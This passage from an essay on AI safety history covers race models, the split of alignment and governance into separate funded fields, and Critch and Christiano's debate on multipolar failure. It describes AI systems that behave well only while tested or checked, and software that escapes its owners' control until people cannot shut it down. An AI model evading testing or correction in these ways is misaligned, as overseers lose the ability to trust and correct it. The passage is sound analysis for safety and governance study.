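The range *µ* matters because a team can gain at most 1 by dropping every precaution. At *µ* = 2, teams can differ in skill by twice that much, so skipping precautions often won't change who wins. At *µ* = 0.5, a weak team can easily beat a strong one by being reckless, so the danger is much greater. Armstrong and colleagues thought people could do little to change *µ*, since it depends mostly on the technology, but suggested steering research towards approaches in which risk-taking brings little advantage.

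In the model, less enmity between teams always reduces the danger or leaves it at zero. "Racing to the Precipice" proposes reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects and agreeing on common aims. Merging also reduces the number of teams, which usually helps. But having fewer teams can increase the danger when teams know only their own capability and the range of capabilities is wide. With enmity (*e*) at 0.5 and the capability range (*µ*) at 6, the chance of disaster is 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

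Surprisingly, giving teams information about their own or their rivals' capabilities never makes the race safer and can make it more dangerous. Two teams that know they are almost level will both drop nearly all their precautions, because the leader could be overtaken if it is careful and the follower has a chance to win. If neither team knows where it stands, a small cut in safety definitely raises the risk of disaster but only slightly improves the team's odds of winning. With two teams and a wide enough range of capability, neither will make that cut.

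A team that already knows its own capability may still be better off learning its rival's. In the last row of the table, where enmity is moderate and skill matters little, full information lowers the danger from 78% to 67%. Armstrong and colleagues would therefore encourage sharing in situations like this one and keep knowledge secret where capability or enmity is higher, though they note that secrecy makes it harder to build trust.

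They thought complete ignorance was close to the situation at the time, though it may sound unrealistic. Research groups knew their own resources but not how hard AI was or which approach would work. Companies are closer to full information when they publish their scores on shared tests and staff move between them. In the model, the danger is greatest when such companies are also close in capability.

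### What the model leaves out

The race happens once, and nobody can punish a team that cuts corners. In the two-team case, the follower gains almost 0.6 by breaking an agreement on full precautions. A penalty of 0.6 that was sure to be imposed would remove the temptation. If inspectors caught only half of all violations, the penalty would have to be 1.2, which is more than a safe win is worth. A penalty that comes after the follower has won may have no effect, for the reason Shulman and Armstrong gave, so a regulator or treaty body would have to find the violation while the team was still building the AI.

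An inspector could help enforce an agreement on precautions without revealing the information that the model treats as dangerous, which is about capability. The inspector would report only whether a team was keeping to the agreed standard, and not how far it had got, so the teams would not learn from the report that they were close together. It is unclear whether anyone could keep the two kinds of information separate in practice. In the discussion of Tomasik's post, one participant mentioned that Shulman's paper had raised lie detection and other advanced forms of transparency, and doubted that governments would tolerate them.

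The same discussion also covered repeated play. A race between the United States and China would have only two parties, and each could watch the other's conduct over time and respond to it. Many unregulated private developers would find cooperation much harder. This argument favours the kind of government control that many people in the field feared for other reasons. The argument also requires a race with several stages, because if the follower can win outright with one secret breakthrough, there is no later round in which to retaliate.

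Unlike the teams in the model, states can also attack each other. In a comment on the same post, James Miller quoted a scenario from one of his books in which a US president orders a thousand hydrogen bombs dropped on China because the Chinese are about to finish an AI and nobody can locate the project. Fear of such an attack could deter a state from breaking an agreement. In the two-team case, if undercutting carried a 75% chance of a war that left everyone with nothing, the expected value of undercutting would fall from 0.8 to 0.2, the same as the follower gets by staying behind.

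Deterrence of this sort would partly reverse the result about information, since a state can only deter what it can detect in advance. But relying on it is frightening, because if the follower thinks losing the race means losing its independence, it has much the same reason to attack a leader that keeps every promise as one that breaks them.

In the model, any team can have complete safety if it is willing to go slowly enough. For the choice between alignment and governance, the model's most important omission is the case where no team can. Suppose the safest AI anyone knew how to build had only a 40% chance of turning out safe. Ending all rivalry would still leave a 60% chance of disaster for anyone who built it. Yudkowsky saw the design problem in something like this way, and for someone who holds that view, a treaty that only makes developers careful isn't enough. It would have to stop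 them from building the AI until researchers knew how to make it safe, and the model doesn't let teams wait.

### From states to companies

By 2019 the most visible competitors were companies, and the paper by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield on cooperation between them relied much less on the idea of a single decisive winner. A company that loses a race to market usually survives, and it is normally subject to a government that can fine it. These differences made the problem look easier to solve than an arms race between states.

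Askell and colleagues named five things that make cooperation more likely, and each corresponds to a number in the earlier example of two companies deciding whether to test. They are greater trust, a larger shared benefit when both test, a smaller loss for a company that tests alone, a smaller gain for one that skips alone, and a worse result when both skip. In the version where skipping alone brings in 2, the trust needed would fall from one half to one third if a company that tests alone got 0.5 instead of nothing, perhaps because some customers reward its caution.

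Beliefs matter more in Askell and colleagues' account than in Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model. If two companies race only because they mistrust each other, correcting their beliefs is enough to stop the race, even if neither company's goals change. Askell and colleagues therefore recommended promoting accurate beliefs about the chances for cooperation and opening more of AI development to outside oversight, along with joint research and incentives for high safety standards. The 2013 model gives reason to worry about a public ranking of who is closest to a breakthrough, but a credible public audit of each company's tests could give the others a reason to keep testing.

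## How governance became a separate field with its own funding and careers

In 2015, almost nobody had a job that would let them do governance work such as designing a public audit of AI companies' safety tests. According to Dafoe, only a handful of people were then working full-time on AI safety of any kind. By 2021, alignment and governance each had their own grants and career advice, and the field's largest funder had separate programmes for them.

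### The 2015 grants

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a Boston nonprofit less than a year old, published its open letter in favour of safe and beneficial AI. Elon Musk saw how many leading researchers had signed and promised $10 million for research. That July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, the institute picked 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to give them about $7 million, part of it from Open Philanthropy. (The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, a later record, has $6.5 million.)

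The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to Nick Bostrom for a joint Oxford–Cambridge centre on AI policy. The other 36 teams shared about $5.5 million, or roughly $150,000 each, and most of their projects were technical. Three teams worked on AI systems that learn what people want by watching them. A MIRI researcher studied how to keep superintelligent systems aligned with human interests. A few projects were about law or society, such as one on who should be liable when an autonomous system causes harm.

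The Future of Life Institute had treated policy differently from the start. Its call for proposals, *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), offered project grants of up to about $500,000 to small groups in any relevant field, and larger grants to set up research centres, but only for AI policy. The institute expected to spend around half the money on computer science, a fifth on policy, and the rest on law, ethics, economics and education. The institute didn't explain there why policy needed a centre. A plausible reason is that computer scientists who became interested in safety already had laboratories and students, while someone who wanted to compare policies for superhuman AI had almost nowhere to do that work.

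Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reviews the results of the foundation's $1,186,000 contribution. Staff thought it unlikely that they would have funded the six policy and strategy projects directly, and they liked 13 of the other projects better. They said they hadn't examined any of the projects in depth. Still, the foundation came away from its first close look at the field more impressed by the technical work.

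The review also mentions a worry that some technical researchers might be relabelling work they would have done anyway as safety research. Governance had a different problem, since few researchers were already doing work that could be relabelled.

### Oxford's programme and its research agenda

The Oxford–Cambridge centre began by doing both technical and governance work. The Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015) says the money was for policy and technical research, and Bostrom wanted computer scientists and mathematicians to work alongside philosophers and policy analysts. The early results that Kumar (2016) lists in *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom* include a paper by Bostrom on whether AI developers should be open about their work, and a draft comparing AI with the development of the atomic bomb. They also include *Safely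 Interruptible Agents*, a paper on alignment, and a collaboration with MIRI on decision theory.

The centre's main research programme, the Governance of AI Program, was narrower. It studied the political and social systems around AI research and left the technical problem of building safe AI to others. Bostrom directed it with Allan Dafoe, who had studied the causes of war at Yale.

Dafoe explained the division of labour in a 2017 talk to effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. He and his colleagues had surveyed AI researchers, and the median respondent gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would turn out extremely badly, possibly with human extinction. Dafoe saw two broad ways to reduce that risk. Computer scientists and mathematicians could work on AI safety, by which he meant roughly technical alignment. Other people could work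 on "AI strategy", an early name for governance.

He also gave a reason why strategy might turn out to be the more important of the two. According to a conjecture he found plausible, alignment isn't very hard if developers have enough time with the final system to test it as thoroughly as regulators test a drug. Without that time, testing is almost impossible. The outcome would then depend on whether developers have the time and the incentive to run the tests, and a race could take away both.

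The 2013 model of racing developers rests on much the same assumption, which may well be false. Unlike a drug in a trial, a capable AI system might notice that it is being tested and behave well until the test is over.

The host, Nathan Labenz, had another reason for thinking the conjecture too optimistic. People have argued for thousands of years about what is good. Dafoe replied that the conjecture covered only whether one person who knew what they wanted could build a superintelligent machine to pursue it. How to combine the wishes of many people, and what they *should* want, were separate questions. His answer leaves alignment to make a machine serve someone and governance to settle who that is, which is quite a clear way to divide the work.

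An audience member asked whether people should simply not build something with a 5% chance of causing extinction. Dafoe replied that they would give up benefits such as a cure for Alzheimer's disease, and that stopping AI progress was "politically infeasible" anyway. His case for strategy therefore depended on two beliefs that people in the safety community later disputed: that enough time would probably make AI safe, and that nobody could stop AI progress.

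Dafoe set out the field in his research agenda of August 2018. He asked readers to imagine that, a year later, a leading AI lab realises that one big push could give it superhuman abilities in areas like hacking, persuasion or military strategy within 6 to 24 months. He asked whether there was a safe way to do it, how the lab should use the result, and what would stop its rivals from rushing to get there first. He defined governance as the work of preparing for that situation and for the other high-stakes effects of advanced AI.

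He sorted the research into three clusters and compared them to the problems of building a new city. Research on the *technical landscape* covers what AI systems might be able to do and when, and is like finding out how strong steel is and what it costs. *AI politics* is like studying what developers, residents and businesses each want and how they might get in one another's way. *Ideal governance* is like drawing up a master plan for what everyone would build if they could cooperate.

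Dafoe's agenda covers AI safety as part of the technical landscape. He asked how much time and money a lab would need to spend on safety late in a project, since that determines how tempting it is to skimp on it. He also asked whether outsiders could tell a safe system from an unsafe one, because inspectors would struggle to enforce a safety agreement if they couldn't. Answering either question requires alignment research, so the founding document of AI governance gave researchers in the field good reason to keep up with alignment work.

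Dafoe wrote that building the right institutions was plausibly "close to a necessary and sufficient condition" for dealing with the catastrophic risks. He listed four of these: lasting totalitarianism, war between great powers, superhuman AI that isn't aligned with human values, and competition that forces everyone to sacrifice what they care about to keep up. Alignment research mainly addresses one of the four, so his claim is easy to believe for the other three.

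It is harder to defend for misaligned AI. If alignment turns out to be difficult, institutions would have to make everyone wait for a solution, and Dafoe had said a year earlier that stopping AI was infeasible.

Dafoe made a better argument for a separate field in an interview that 80,000 Hours published that May, *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). He thought extreme risks could arise even if AI technology stopped improving and people just collected more data and built more sensors. Satellites and undersea sensors might reveal the submarines that countries rely on to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A dictator might use autonomous weapons against crowds that soldiers would refuse to fire on. Either disaster could happen even if the machines did exactly what their owners intended, so better alignment wouldn't prevent it.

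The programme had almost a dozen people by then, but Jade Leung, one of its researchers, told Kumar that it had no sufficiently robust near-term recommendations because too much was uncertain. More money for this kind of work came from a second round of grants. The Future of Life Institute's *2018 AI Grant Recipients* describes a programme on governing advanced AI that would study, among other things, Chinese policy thinking and whether anyone could verify an agreement on how states develop and use AI.

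### How Open Philanthropy came to have two programmes

Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, announced in 2016 that AI would be a major priority for the foundation. *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* distinguished accidents, in which a powerful system pursues a goal its designers didn't intend, from misuse by authoritarians, terrorists or others seeking power. Karnofsky believed that work on important technical problems could make accidents less likely. He was more tentative about strategy and policy, where he "preliminarily" felt there was considerable scope for analysis, and he particularly wanted institutions with policy expertise to think about misuse.

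This comes close to assigning each kind of danger to a different kind of researcher. But Karnofsky didn't think the dangers were fully separate, since he also warned that institutions racing to deploy powerful systems might not take enough precautions against accidents.

At first one programme officer, Daniel Dewey, was in charge of the whole area. In a 2017 talk, he divided it into "misalignment risks" and "strategic risks", the second meaning risks from how governments, companies and other powerful actors would respond to the prospect of advanced AI. He thought effective altruists had paid less attention to strategic risks. He wanted to build a research field for each, and said openly that the two efforts were going differently.

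For alignment, the people with the right skills were already working in machine learning. Dewey's job was to interest them in the problem and pay for their time. Open Philanthropy had made large grants to Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley and Yoshua Bengio's in Montreal, and when it invited academics to a workshop, they took to the subject quickly. For strategy, Dewey wanted people who understood geopolitics and the history of technology as well as machine learning. He knew of no academic discipline that trained them, and admitted that Open Philanthropy was "not really sure how to build this field". It was making scattered, experimental grants to see who would be good at the work.

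By January 2019, Luke Muehlhauser, the former head of MIRI, was handling the largest governance grant, and he went on to lead the governance half of the programme. He later wrote that the foundation's alignment and governance work had been less clearly separated in 2015, before he took on that role.

That grant was to launch a think tank in Washington, known as CSET. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* records it as $55 million over five years, nearly 37 times what Bostrom's centre had received in 2015. Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019* names it as the foundation's largest AI recommendation of the year. It made up about half of the roughly $110 million that Open Philanthropy had ever given to the cause, based on the total in Inside Philanthropy's *Important But Neglected*. Two more grants in 2021 added nearly $47 million.

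The foundation was betting largely on Jason Matheny, who had run the research agency of the US intelligence services. It expected governments to face growing demands to act on AI, and wanted officials to have good advice when they did. It thought national security officials were often too focused on staying ahead of rivals in technology, which does nothing to prevent accidents and could make them more likely.

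Open Philanthropy also listed ways the grant might do harm. CSET could bring on regulation too early by drawing officials' attention to AI, a danger Karnofsky had also feared in 2016. So the biggest governance grant of the period went to an organisation whose funder hoped it would not lead to much regulation soon. This made sense for a funder that didn't know which laws would help.

### Not knowing what to aim for

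Muehlhauser focused on this ignorance in his 2020 account of the governance grants. He was looking for "intermediate goals", things people could achieve now that would clearly improve the odds of a good outcome later, but Open Philanthropy found few. For example, tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the danger, but it might also give the lead to countries with lower safety standards. Faster AI progress might bring economic growth that makes politics less zero-sum, or it might leave too little time to prepare.

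Muehlhauser called this "sign uncertainty", meaning that nobody knows whether the effect of reaching a goal would be positive or negative. It can ruin the case for a grant. In his example, a $1 million grant has a 60% chance of doing nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit. The expected benefit is 40 units, at $25,000 per unit. Now suppose, using invented figures, that the 40% consists of a 25% chance of doing 100 units of good and a 15% chance of doing 100 units of harm. The grant still has a 40% chance of having an effect, but the expected benefit falls to 10 units, at $100,000 per unit.

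In 2021 Muehlhauser returned to the subject, writing for readers who shared his outlook, and gave three reasons why he struggled to spend the governance money as fast as he wanted. First, only a few thousand people were what he called longtermists, people who give great weight to how their actions affect the far future, and very few of them had the skills for AI governance. Second, he could pay people with any outlook to pursue a good goal, but he didn't know which goals were good. Third, he found it hard to delegate that question to researchers who weren't longtermists, because they would approach it differently.

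The lack of good goals troubled him most. He had spent hundreds of hours discussing them with other experienced people and found very little agreement, even on whether slower AI progress would make a catastrophe less likely. There might even have been less agreement than a few years earlier. The few goals he considered clearly worthwhile included particular lines of alignment research, so although he led governance grantmaking, he was more confident about some technical work than about most policies.

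It can also be unclear whether technical work helps or harms. In the racing model, a better safety method makes a disaster slightly more likely if only the follower has it. But most people in the community could agree that they wanted reliable control over AI systems, and they had no comparable agreement about what they wanted from governments.

One reader with experience of long-term planning in government thought Muehlhauser was too pessimistic. The reader had found it fairly easy to identify useful goals, such as ensuring that the people in charge during a crisis are well equipped to decide. The reader had also seen hardly any of the scenario planning and tabletop exercises that other fields use. Muehlhauser answered that people had done a fair amount of such work in private, but it had usually failed to convince anyone who didn't already agree. Some of his colleagues didn't object to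 making governments better informed but doubted that it would make a decisive difference.

The reader seems right that goals like this are easy to find, but they are mostly ways to prepare to act. An official can't use them to decide whether to speed AI up or slow it down.

### Careers on separate tracks

If nobody knows what to aim for, it may make sense to get into a position to act later. Muehlhauser recommended this to most people interested in governance, advising them to build skills and credibility, preferably in places that would matter during an "AI crunch time", when people would make the most important decisions. He guessed that such a period, if it came this century, would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060 and last 2 to 15 years. The key decisions would fall to national security and technology officials in a few countries, the AI companies with the most computing power,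 and perhaps some chip makers.

A person who took this advice might spend years in a government department before doing anything specifically about AI catastrophe, while someone going into alignment could start on the problem as a student. In May 2018 Open Philanthropy awarded PhD fellowships worth about $1,245,000 over five years to seven machine learning researchers, chosen from more than 180 applicants. It gave two more people scholarships that year to grow, in its words, "the field of technical AI safety". For governance, it set up a Technology Policy Fellowship, which was open to people who knew little about policymaking.

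Career advice was also separate. 80,000 Hours published guides to AI policy careers, and other organisations wrote about jobs in the US Congress and in European institutions. The AGI Safety Fundamentals courses, through which many people entered the field from 2021, came to offer separate alignment and governance tracks, so newcomers could choose between the two before they had done any research.

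Even advice that favored neither field tended to separate people. In the 2018 interview with Wiblin and Harris, Dafoe told people not to hunt for the single most valuable problem, since nobody knew what it was, but to consider their background, their interests, and which scholars or policymakers they would feel at home with. This is reasonable advice for each person, but if a few hundred people follow it, the programmers will mostly go to alignment and the political scientists to governance, regardless of which field needs them more.

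Muehlhauser did advise anyone who hoped to settle the big strategic questions to study both alignment and governance, and ideally to work first in both a key government and a top AI lab, though few people could do all of that quickly.

### Why the fields separated

Much of the split is due to the different skills the two fields require. Few people are good at both proving that a learning algorithm is safe to interrupt and predicting how China will respond to an American export rule. Dafoe thought this difference also explained why governance started later. He told Wiblin and Harris that governance was about two years behind safety, probably because AI researchers had noticed the danger first, while social scientists and policymakers were further from the technology.

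Differences in skills only partly explain the split. The Oxford–Cambridge centre had put mathematicians and policy analysts in one group, and Dafoe's agenda needed people who could follow both subjects, but universities made such a mixture hard to maintain. A student who wanted to work on alignment could join a computer science department and present at the usual conferences, so Dewey could build that field with ordinary academic grants. Governance had no department, so its funders had to create institutions like GovAI and CSET. These institutions then had their own staff and their own audiences to impress.

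This explanation fits employers outside the universities less well. OpenAI had both a policy team and safety researchers, so people at the same company could work in either field and still meet colleagues in the other.

Open Philanthropy had much of the money, but it probably reinforced the division between technical and governance work rather than creating it. The Future of Life Institute had already reserved its centre grants for policy in 2015, and Dafoe was describing safety and strategy as separate kinds of work while Dewey still ran all of Open Philanthropy's AI grants. Separate programmes gave applicants a reason to present a project as either technical or governance work, though the foundation did make some grants that covered both.

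Caution about politics helps to explain why the field was mostly research, training and private advice, with little public campaigning. Some people feared that AI safety would become a partisan issue, as climate change had. *Trying for five minutes on AI strategy* also raised this concern. One reader replied that polarisation was probably inevitable, since safety researchers would need somebody to slow AI down, and this would hurt companies and many of their customers. Fear of a political fight doesn't explain why governance became a separate field, because people could have avoided politics by staying out of governance altogether.

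Governance researchers also kept some discussions private because they worried about spreading dangerous ideas, and because one person who published them could undo everyone else's restraint.

### What governance researchers may not have heard

In 2019 a writer who followed alignment research closely asked in an online discussion who was working on global coordination. Someone then gave the writer access to some of the private documents, and the writer found a worrying mismatch.

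All the governance documents in this small sample seemed to assume that developers could build an AI that was both safe and competitive, meaning able to compete with those of less careful rivals, if they spent a reasonable amount on safety. Coordination then meant stopping developers from spending too little on safety in order to get ahead. Some alignment researchers had become much less hopeful, and thought such an AI might be impossible to build at *any* feasible level of spending. In that case, the world would eventually have to stop, limit, or at least slow AI development.

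If the pessimists were right, checking each developer's precautions would not be enough, and governments would need a way to stop anyone from building such an AI. A governance researcher who hadn't heard the pessimistic view would have had little reason to work on that, especially after Dafoe called stopping AI infeasible.

One participant suggested convincing researchers at the leading organisations that safe, competitive AI was impossible and letting them pass the message on. The writer doubted this would work, because alignment researchers mostly didn't think it was their job to produce evidence that their problem was too hard. The writer knew of someone who had left a safety organisation partly for that reason, and of another researcher who privately had little idea how their work would ever lead to a safe and competitive AI. As far as the writer knew, neither view was easy to find in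 public. If a few researchers spoke up, their governance colleagues might dismiss them as outliers.

This evidence is thin, since the writer had seen only a few documents and asked whether the impression was correct. One person agreed that it matched most governance researchers who weren't closely involved in alignment, with Bostrom as an exception. Another said their impression was very different, at least on the claims about what alignment researchers privately believed. The mismatch is credible because Dafoe's public talk two years earlier contained both assumptions that worried the writer.

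People could also have reasons other than ignorance for working on modest agreements. A participant who placed themselves about midway between the writer and the typical governance researcher put the chance of transformative general AI within 20 years at about 10%, and the chance of one that resisted correction at about 6%. These figures imply that such an AI, if it arrived in that time, would have about a 60% chance of resisting correction. The participant gave extreme global cooperation only about a 5% chance. They wanted more people to work on it, but were happy for many governance researchers to pursue less drastic measures that were more likely to happen, and to build credibility.

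That is a defensible bet if the credibility can later support stronger measures. It works less well if the researchers who have earned that credibility still believe careful testing will be enough. The writer proposed a private forum where alignment researchers could be frank about their doubts.

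## The argument that individually aligned systems can still fail together

Some alignment researchers privately doubted that anyone could solve their problem at a price companies would pay, but a smaller group worried that solving it might not prevent a catastrophe. Even if every company and government had AI systems that did what it wanted, the owners would still compete, and their systems would deal with one another faster than people could follow. If that could end in catastrophe, somebody would have to work on how the owners and their systems interact, as well as on alignment.

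The early case for putting design first gave little reason to worry that individually aligned systems could fail together, because a friendly machine that formed a singleton would have no competitors. The worry applies to what Bostrom called multipolar scenarios, in which no single agent dominates.

### Away from the single mind

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler observed that studies of superintelligence usually pictured AI as the mind of a rational agent, an abstraction that began as an idealised model of human decision-makers. He suggested looking instead at how people produce AI systems, what tasks the systems perform and what they make possible. In his model, Comprehensive AI Services, AI is a growing range of services, and a system that acts on its own is just one kind of product. If he is right, there may never be a first superintelligence whose design determines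 the outcome.

Drexler returned to the model four years later in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*. He thought it still fitted reality quite well, even though large language models were very different from anything he had anticipated. It fits less well in one respect, because a few companies now sell very general models that customers use for thousands of tasks.

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano expected an AI catastrophe to begin less dramatically than in the stereotype of a malicious AI that surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage. Machine learning makes people better at getting what they can measure. A hospital, for example, can measure how soon it discharges patients more easily than how healthy they are a year later, and a system that speeds up discharges may worsen patients' later health. Christiano thought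 such failures across society could amount to a slow catastrophe. He also thought training could favour patterns of behaviour that expand their own influence, as competition does in economies and ecosystems, and that these could eventually cause a sudden breakdown.

Christiano's story involves many AI systems rather than a single one, but he still treated alignment as the main problem. He was describing what happens if people *fail* at intent alignment, which means getting a system to try to do what its overseers want.

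### Four kinds of delegation

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, questioned whether alignment in this sense was enough. They treated the use of AI as delegation and distinguished four cases by the number of people and systems involved. The examples in this table are only illustrations:

| Case | Example | What the people involved need |
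|---|---|---|
| Single/single | A doctor uses one system to plan treatments | The system does what the doctor wants |
| Single/multi | A company runs a thousand systems in its supply chain | The systems' combined behaviour is what the company wants |
| Multi/single | Several countries share one system that runs a power grid | The countries agree on what it should do and who can stop it |
| Multi/multi | Rival banks each run their own trading systems | The banks' conflicts and the systems' interactions both stay under control |

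An institution can count as a single human if it is organised well enough for a system to treat it as one person. Critch and Krueger did not settle when an institution meets that condition.

Most technical research on AI catastrophe had focused on the single/single case. Critch and Krueger suggested that this was partly because that case is easier to think about. If AI wiped out humanity, it would obviously not have done what people wanted, and getting a system to do what even one person wants is still hard, so the single/single case seems a natural place to start.

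Critch and Krueger doubted that the world would stay for long with one person or institution delegating to one powerful system. They argued that once such delegation works, outsiders will want a share of the control. The creators may disagree about how to use the system, especially if they never expected to succeed and so never discussed the question. They can also make money by selling copies, and rival groups that see what the system can do will try to build their own. Critch and Krueger called this the multiplicity thesis. It fits the history of language models well, but it assumes that nobody uses the first powerful system to stop everyone else, which is what Yudkowsky had expected a friendly AI to do.

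When several developers are involved, preventing a disaster may not be any single team's job. In one of Critch and Krueger's examples, Group A runs a powerful system that lacks one crucial ability. Group B publishes an algorithm that provides this ability, and Group A's system finds and uses it. People can no longer stop the system, and neither group has tried to make the combination safe.

Critch and Krueger also described a slower route through the economy. Companies that run without people might spread from finance and manufacturing into mining and forestry, until together they could supply everything they needed. People would then have nothing to offer them in trade and therefore no leverage. Critch and Krueger thought the side effects would probably be deadly, because people need air, water, food and temperatures within narrow limits, while machines can already work under the sea and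 on Mars.

How urgent this problem is depends on whether people could solve it once it arose. Critch and Krueger gave examples on both sides. Governments agreed to ban the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage, but competing traders' algorithms helped cause the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices briefly collapsed. They recommended preparing for the multi/multi case as a precaution, without predicting whether people would solve the problem in time for AI. They declined to rank the 29 research directions they described.

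Later that year, Andrew Critch scored several areas in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, though he called the scores entirely subjective. For helpfulness in preventing extinction, he gave 1 out of 10 to preference learning, in which a system works out what a person wants. But he gave only 2 to multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains several systems together. He evidently didn't think research would help just because it involved more than one system.

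### A catastrophe without a culprit

Critch and Krueger had described these dangers in fairly abstract terms. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, told them as stories. The main one, "The Production Web", goes like this:

1. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language with planning, and competing companies turn it into software that assists managers.
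2. Managers find that the software can run their staff directly. Companies that don't use it fall behind.
3. The most automated companies negotiate faster, so they increasingly trade with one another. Those in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing eventually form a network that needs nothing from outside.
4. One of them develops software that can do engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace nearly all the human workers, who get generous retirement packages.
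5. Banks run by people are too slow, so the companies switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the paper trail. Goods are so cheap that nobody can easily show in court that consumers have suffered harm.
6. Board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or only appeasing them. By the time everyone is sure that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, people depend on the factories and can't shut them down.
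7. Production gradually uses up or destroys farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until people can no longer survive.

Critch then changed the details but kept the same ending. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, the banks automate too, and governments demand detailed reports. But countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance.

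Critch called this a robust agent-agnostic process, where an agent is any person, organisation or machine that makes decisions. It is *robust* because it tends to continue if something disturbs one part, and *agent-agnostic* because it doesn't much matter which agent carries out which step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and different people can take the lead along the way. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped with the concept, explained, writing as tkgilbert, that roles and market structure account for such outcomes better than the choices of particular firms.

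In "The Production Web", competition keeps the process going. If one company refuses to automate, another takes its customers, so making that company's software safer changes little. Critch saw two ways to intervene. One was to give all the agents strong preferences against human extinction, which is close to alignment. The other was to reduce the competitive pressure and find more cooperative ways for companies to deal with one another, which is much closer to governance. He considered both valuable and arguably necessary.

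The process can also be very fast. In another of Critch's stories, two countries build systems to monitor each other's weapons, and each threatens to annihilate the other if its system detects an attack. One system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. Having people make the final decision doesn't help if they have orders to retaliate and the system gives them false information. A more reliable detector would make the accident less likely, but so would an agreement that removed the threats.

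The slow version depends on very efficient markets. As one reader objected, large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may turn against a business that replaces its staff. Such friction would slow the process, though it might not stop it.

### Would aligned systems warn their owners?

Christiano replied under Critch's post that the production story depends on the systems in it being misaligned. He saw little reason why software that wants what a company's shareholders want would use their property in ways that kill them. An aligned company could automate fully, match its rivals' efficiency, and still pass the proceeds to its shareholders. Software acting as its chief executive would also warn the board of the danger and ask for help preventing it. If oxygen ran short, the software would work as hard to secure oxygen as it had to build factories.

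Critch's own wording supports this objection. He described the companies' true objectives as opaque networks of parameters that training had tuned for productive business practices, which doesn't sound like software aligned with what shareholders want.

Critch answered by describing how a board might lose control of its company's software. At first the software consults the board regularly. Then competitors start skipping these consultations and make decisions faster, so the board tells its own software to consult it less. The software may warn that it will follow the board's wishes less closely as a result, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wants the others to stop, but none manages to reach an agreement. The two companies that skip tests face the same problem, except that here companies skip consultations between their boards and their software.

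Christiano still called such a system misaligned. A system that behaves well only when somebody can check, and that understands its actions will kill its owners, is a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent.

They were partly using the word "aligned" differently. Critch treated alignment as a matter of degree, and thought it dangerous to treat an almost fully aligned system as if it were fully aligned. If a system preserves 99.99% of what its owners care about in each decision, and the losses multiply, only about 37% is left after 10,000 decisions. But losses don't have to multiply. A good employee who misunderstands an instruction will usually notice and correct the mistake, and a system that really wants to help has reason to do the same. Critch doubted that AI systems would correct themselves this reliably.

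They also disagreed about how much it costs to look after people. Christiano argued that an owner who spends a little on human needs falls behind very slowly. In his example, everyone else reinvests 99% of their income and one owner reinvests 95%. He estimated that by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, that owner's share has fallen by about half. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction of income reinvested, the loss is smaller, about 31%. But the result depends heavily on how much the owner can reinvest. By the same calculation, an owner who could reinvest only 50%, perhaps because people had to approve every major decision, would be left with about 1% of the original share.

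Critch agreed that supporting people would take few resources in the long run, but thought that ignoring human values could bring a larger advantage early on. He argued that groups with a simple aim, such as maximising production, would find it easier to cooperate with one another than groups with complicated human values. Christiano asked why an American and a Chinese manufacturer would share their methods just because both wanted to produce more, since a firm that gives its insights away loses to one that sells them. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained. But aligned companies could make the same deal, so this doesn't explain why companies that ignore human values would win.

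Another participant thought governments would step in. At the time, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced over $40 trillion of the world economy's more than $130 trillion, and China produced over $14 trillion. A few governments therefore had authority over the companies that mattered, and there were few enough of them to bargain with one another. If their AI advisers were honest, leaders would learn that they were going to die along with everyone else. This participant concluded that reasonably good one-to-one alignment would remove most of the risk.

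Critch was not persuaded. He estimated at least a 10% chance this century that two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out. He put the chance of a takeover by a single power at about 3% at most. These are personal judgements, but they reverse the priorities in Yudkowsky's argument.

Critch's argument requires that staying answerable to people puts a company at a serious disadvantage, or that small departures from what its owners want build up without correction. It also requires that the owners fail to reach an agreement even after their own systems have warned them. Christiano's position requires systems that stay faithful when nobody is checking and lose little by doing so, and owners who listen to them.

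Christiano seems right that the production story, as written, involves misaligned systems. But his standard for alignment is far higher than the one a company must meet to sell a product. Critch expected developers to release systems once they were reliable enough to give their users an advantage, without waiting until they were reliable enough for a world full of them to be safe. If so, competition would help determine how well developers aligned their systems.

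Critch and Christiano both thought that alignment and cooperation mattered, but they disagreed about what an additional researcher should work on. Critch expected technology companies to pay for one-to-one alignment anyway, because they want products that obey, so he wanted newcomers to work on bargaining and cooperation. He wasn't asking existing alignment researchers to stop. Christiano pointed out that the companies in the story try to make their systems do what they want and fail, which suggests that they need more help with alignment. He also thought that improving coordination among today's people and institutions was generally more valuable than the technical research on groups of AI systems that Critch favoured. He was therefore quite favourable to governance, though he rejected much of Critch's argument for looking beyond alignment.

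### A game that defeats nearly aligned agents

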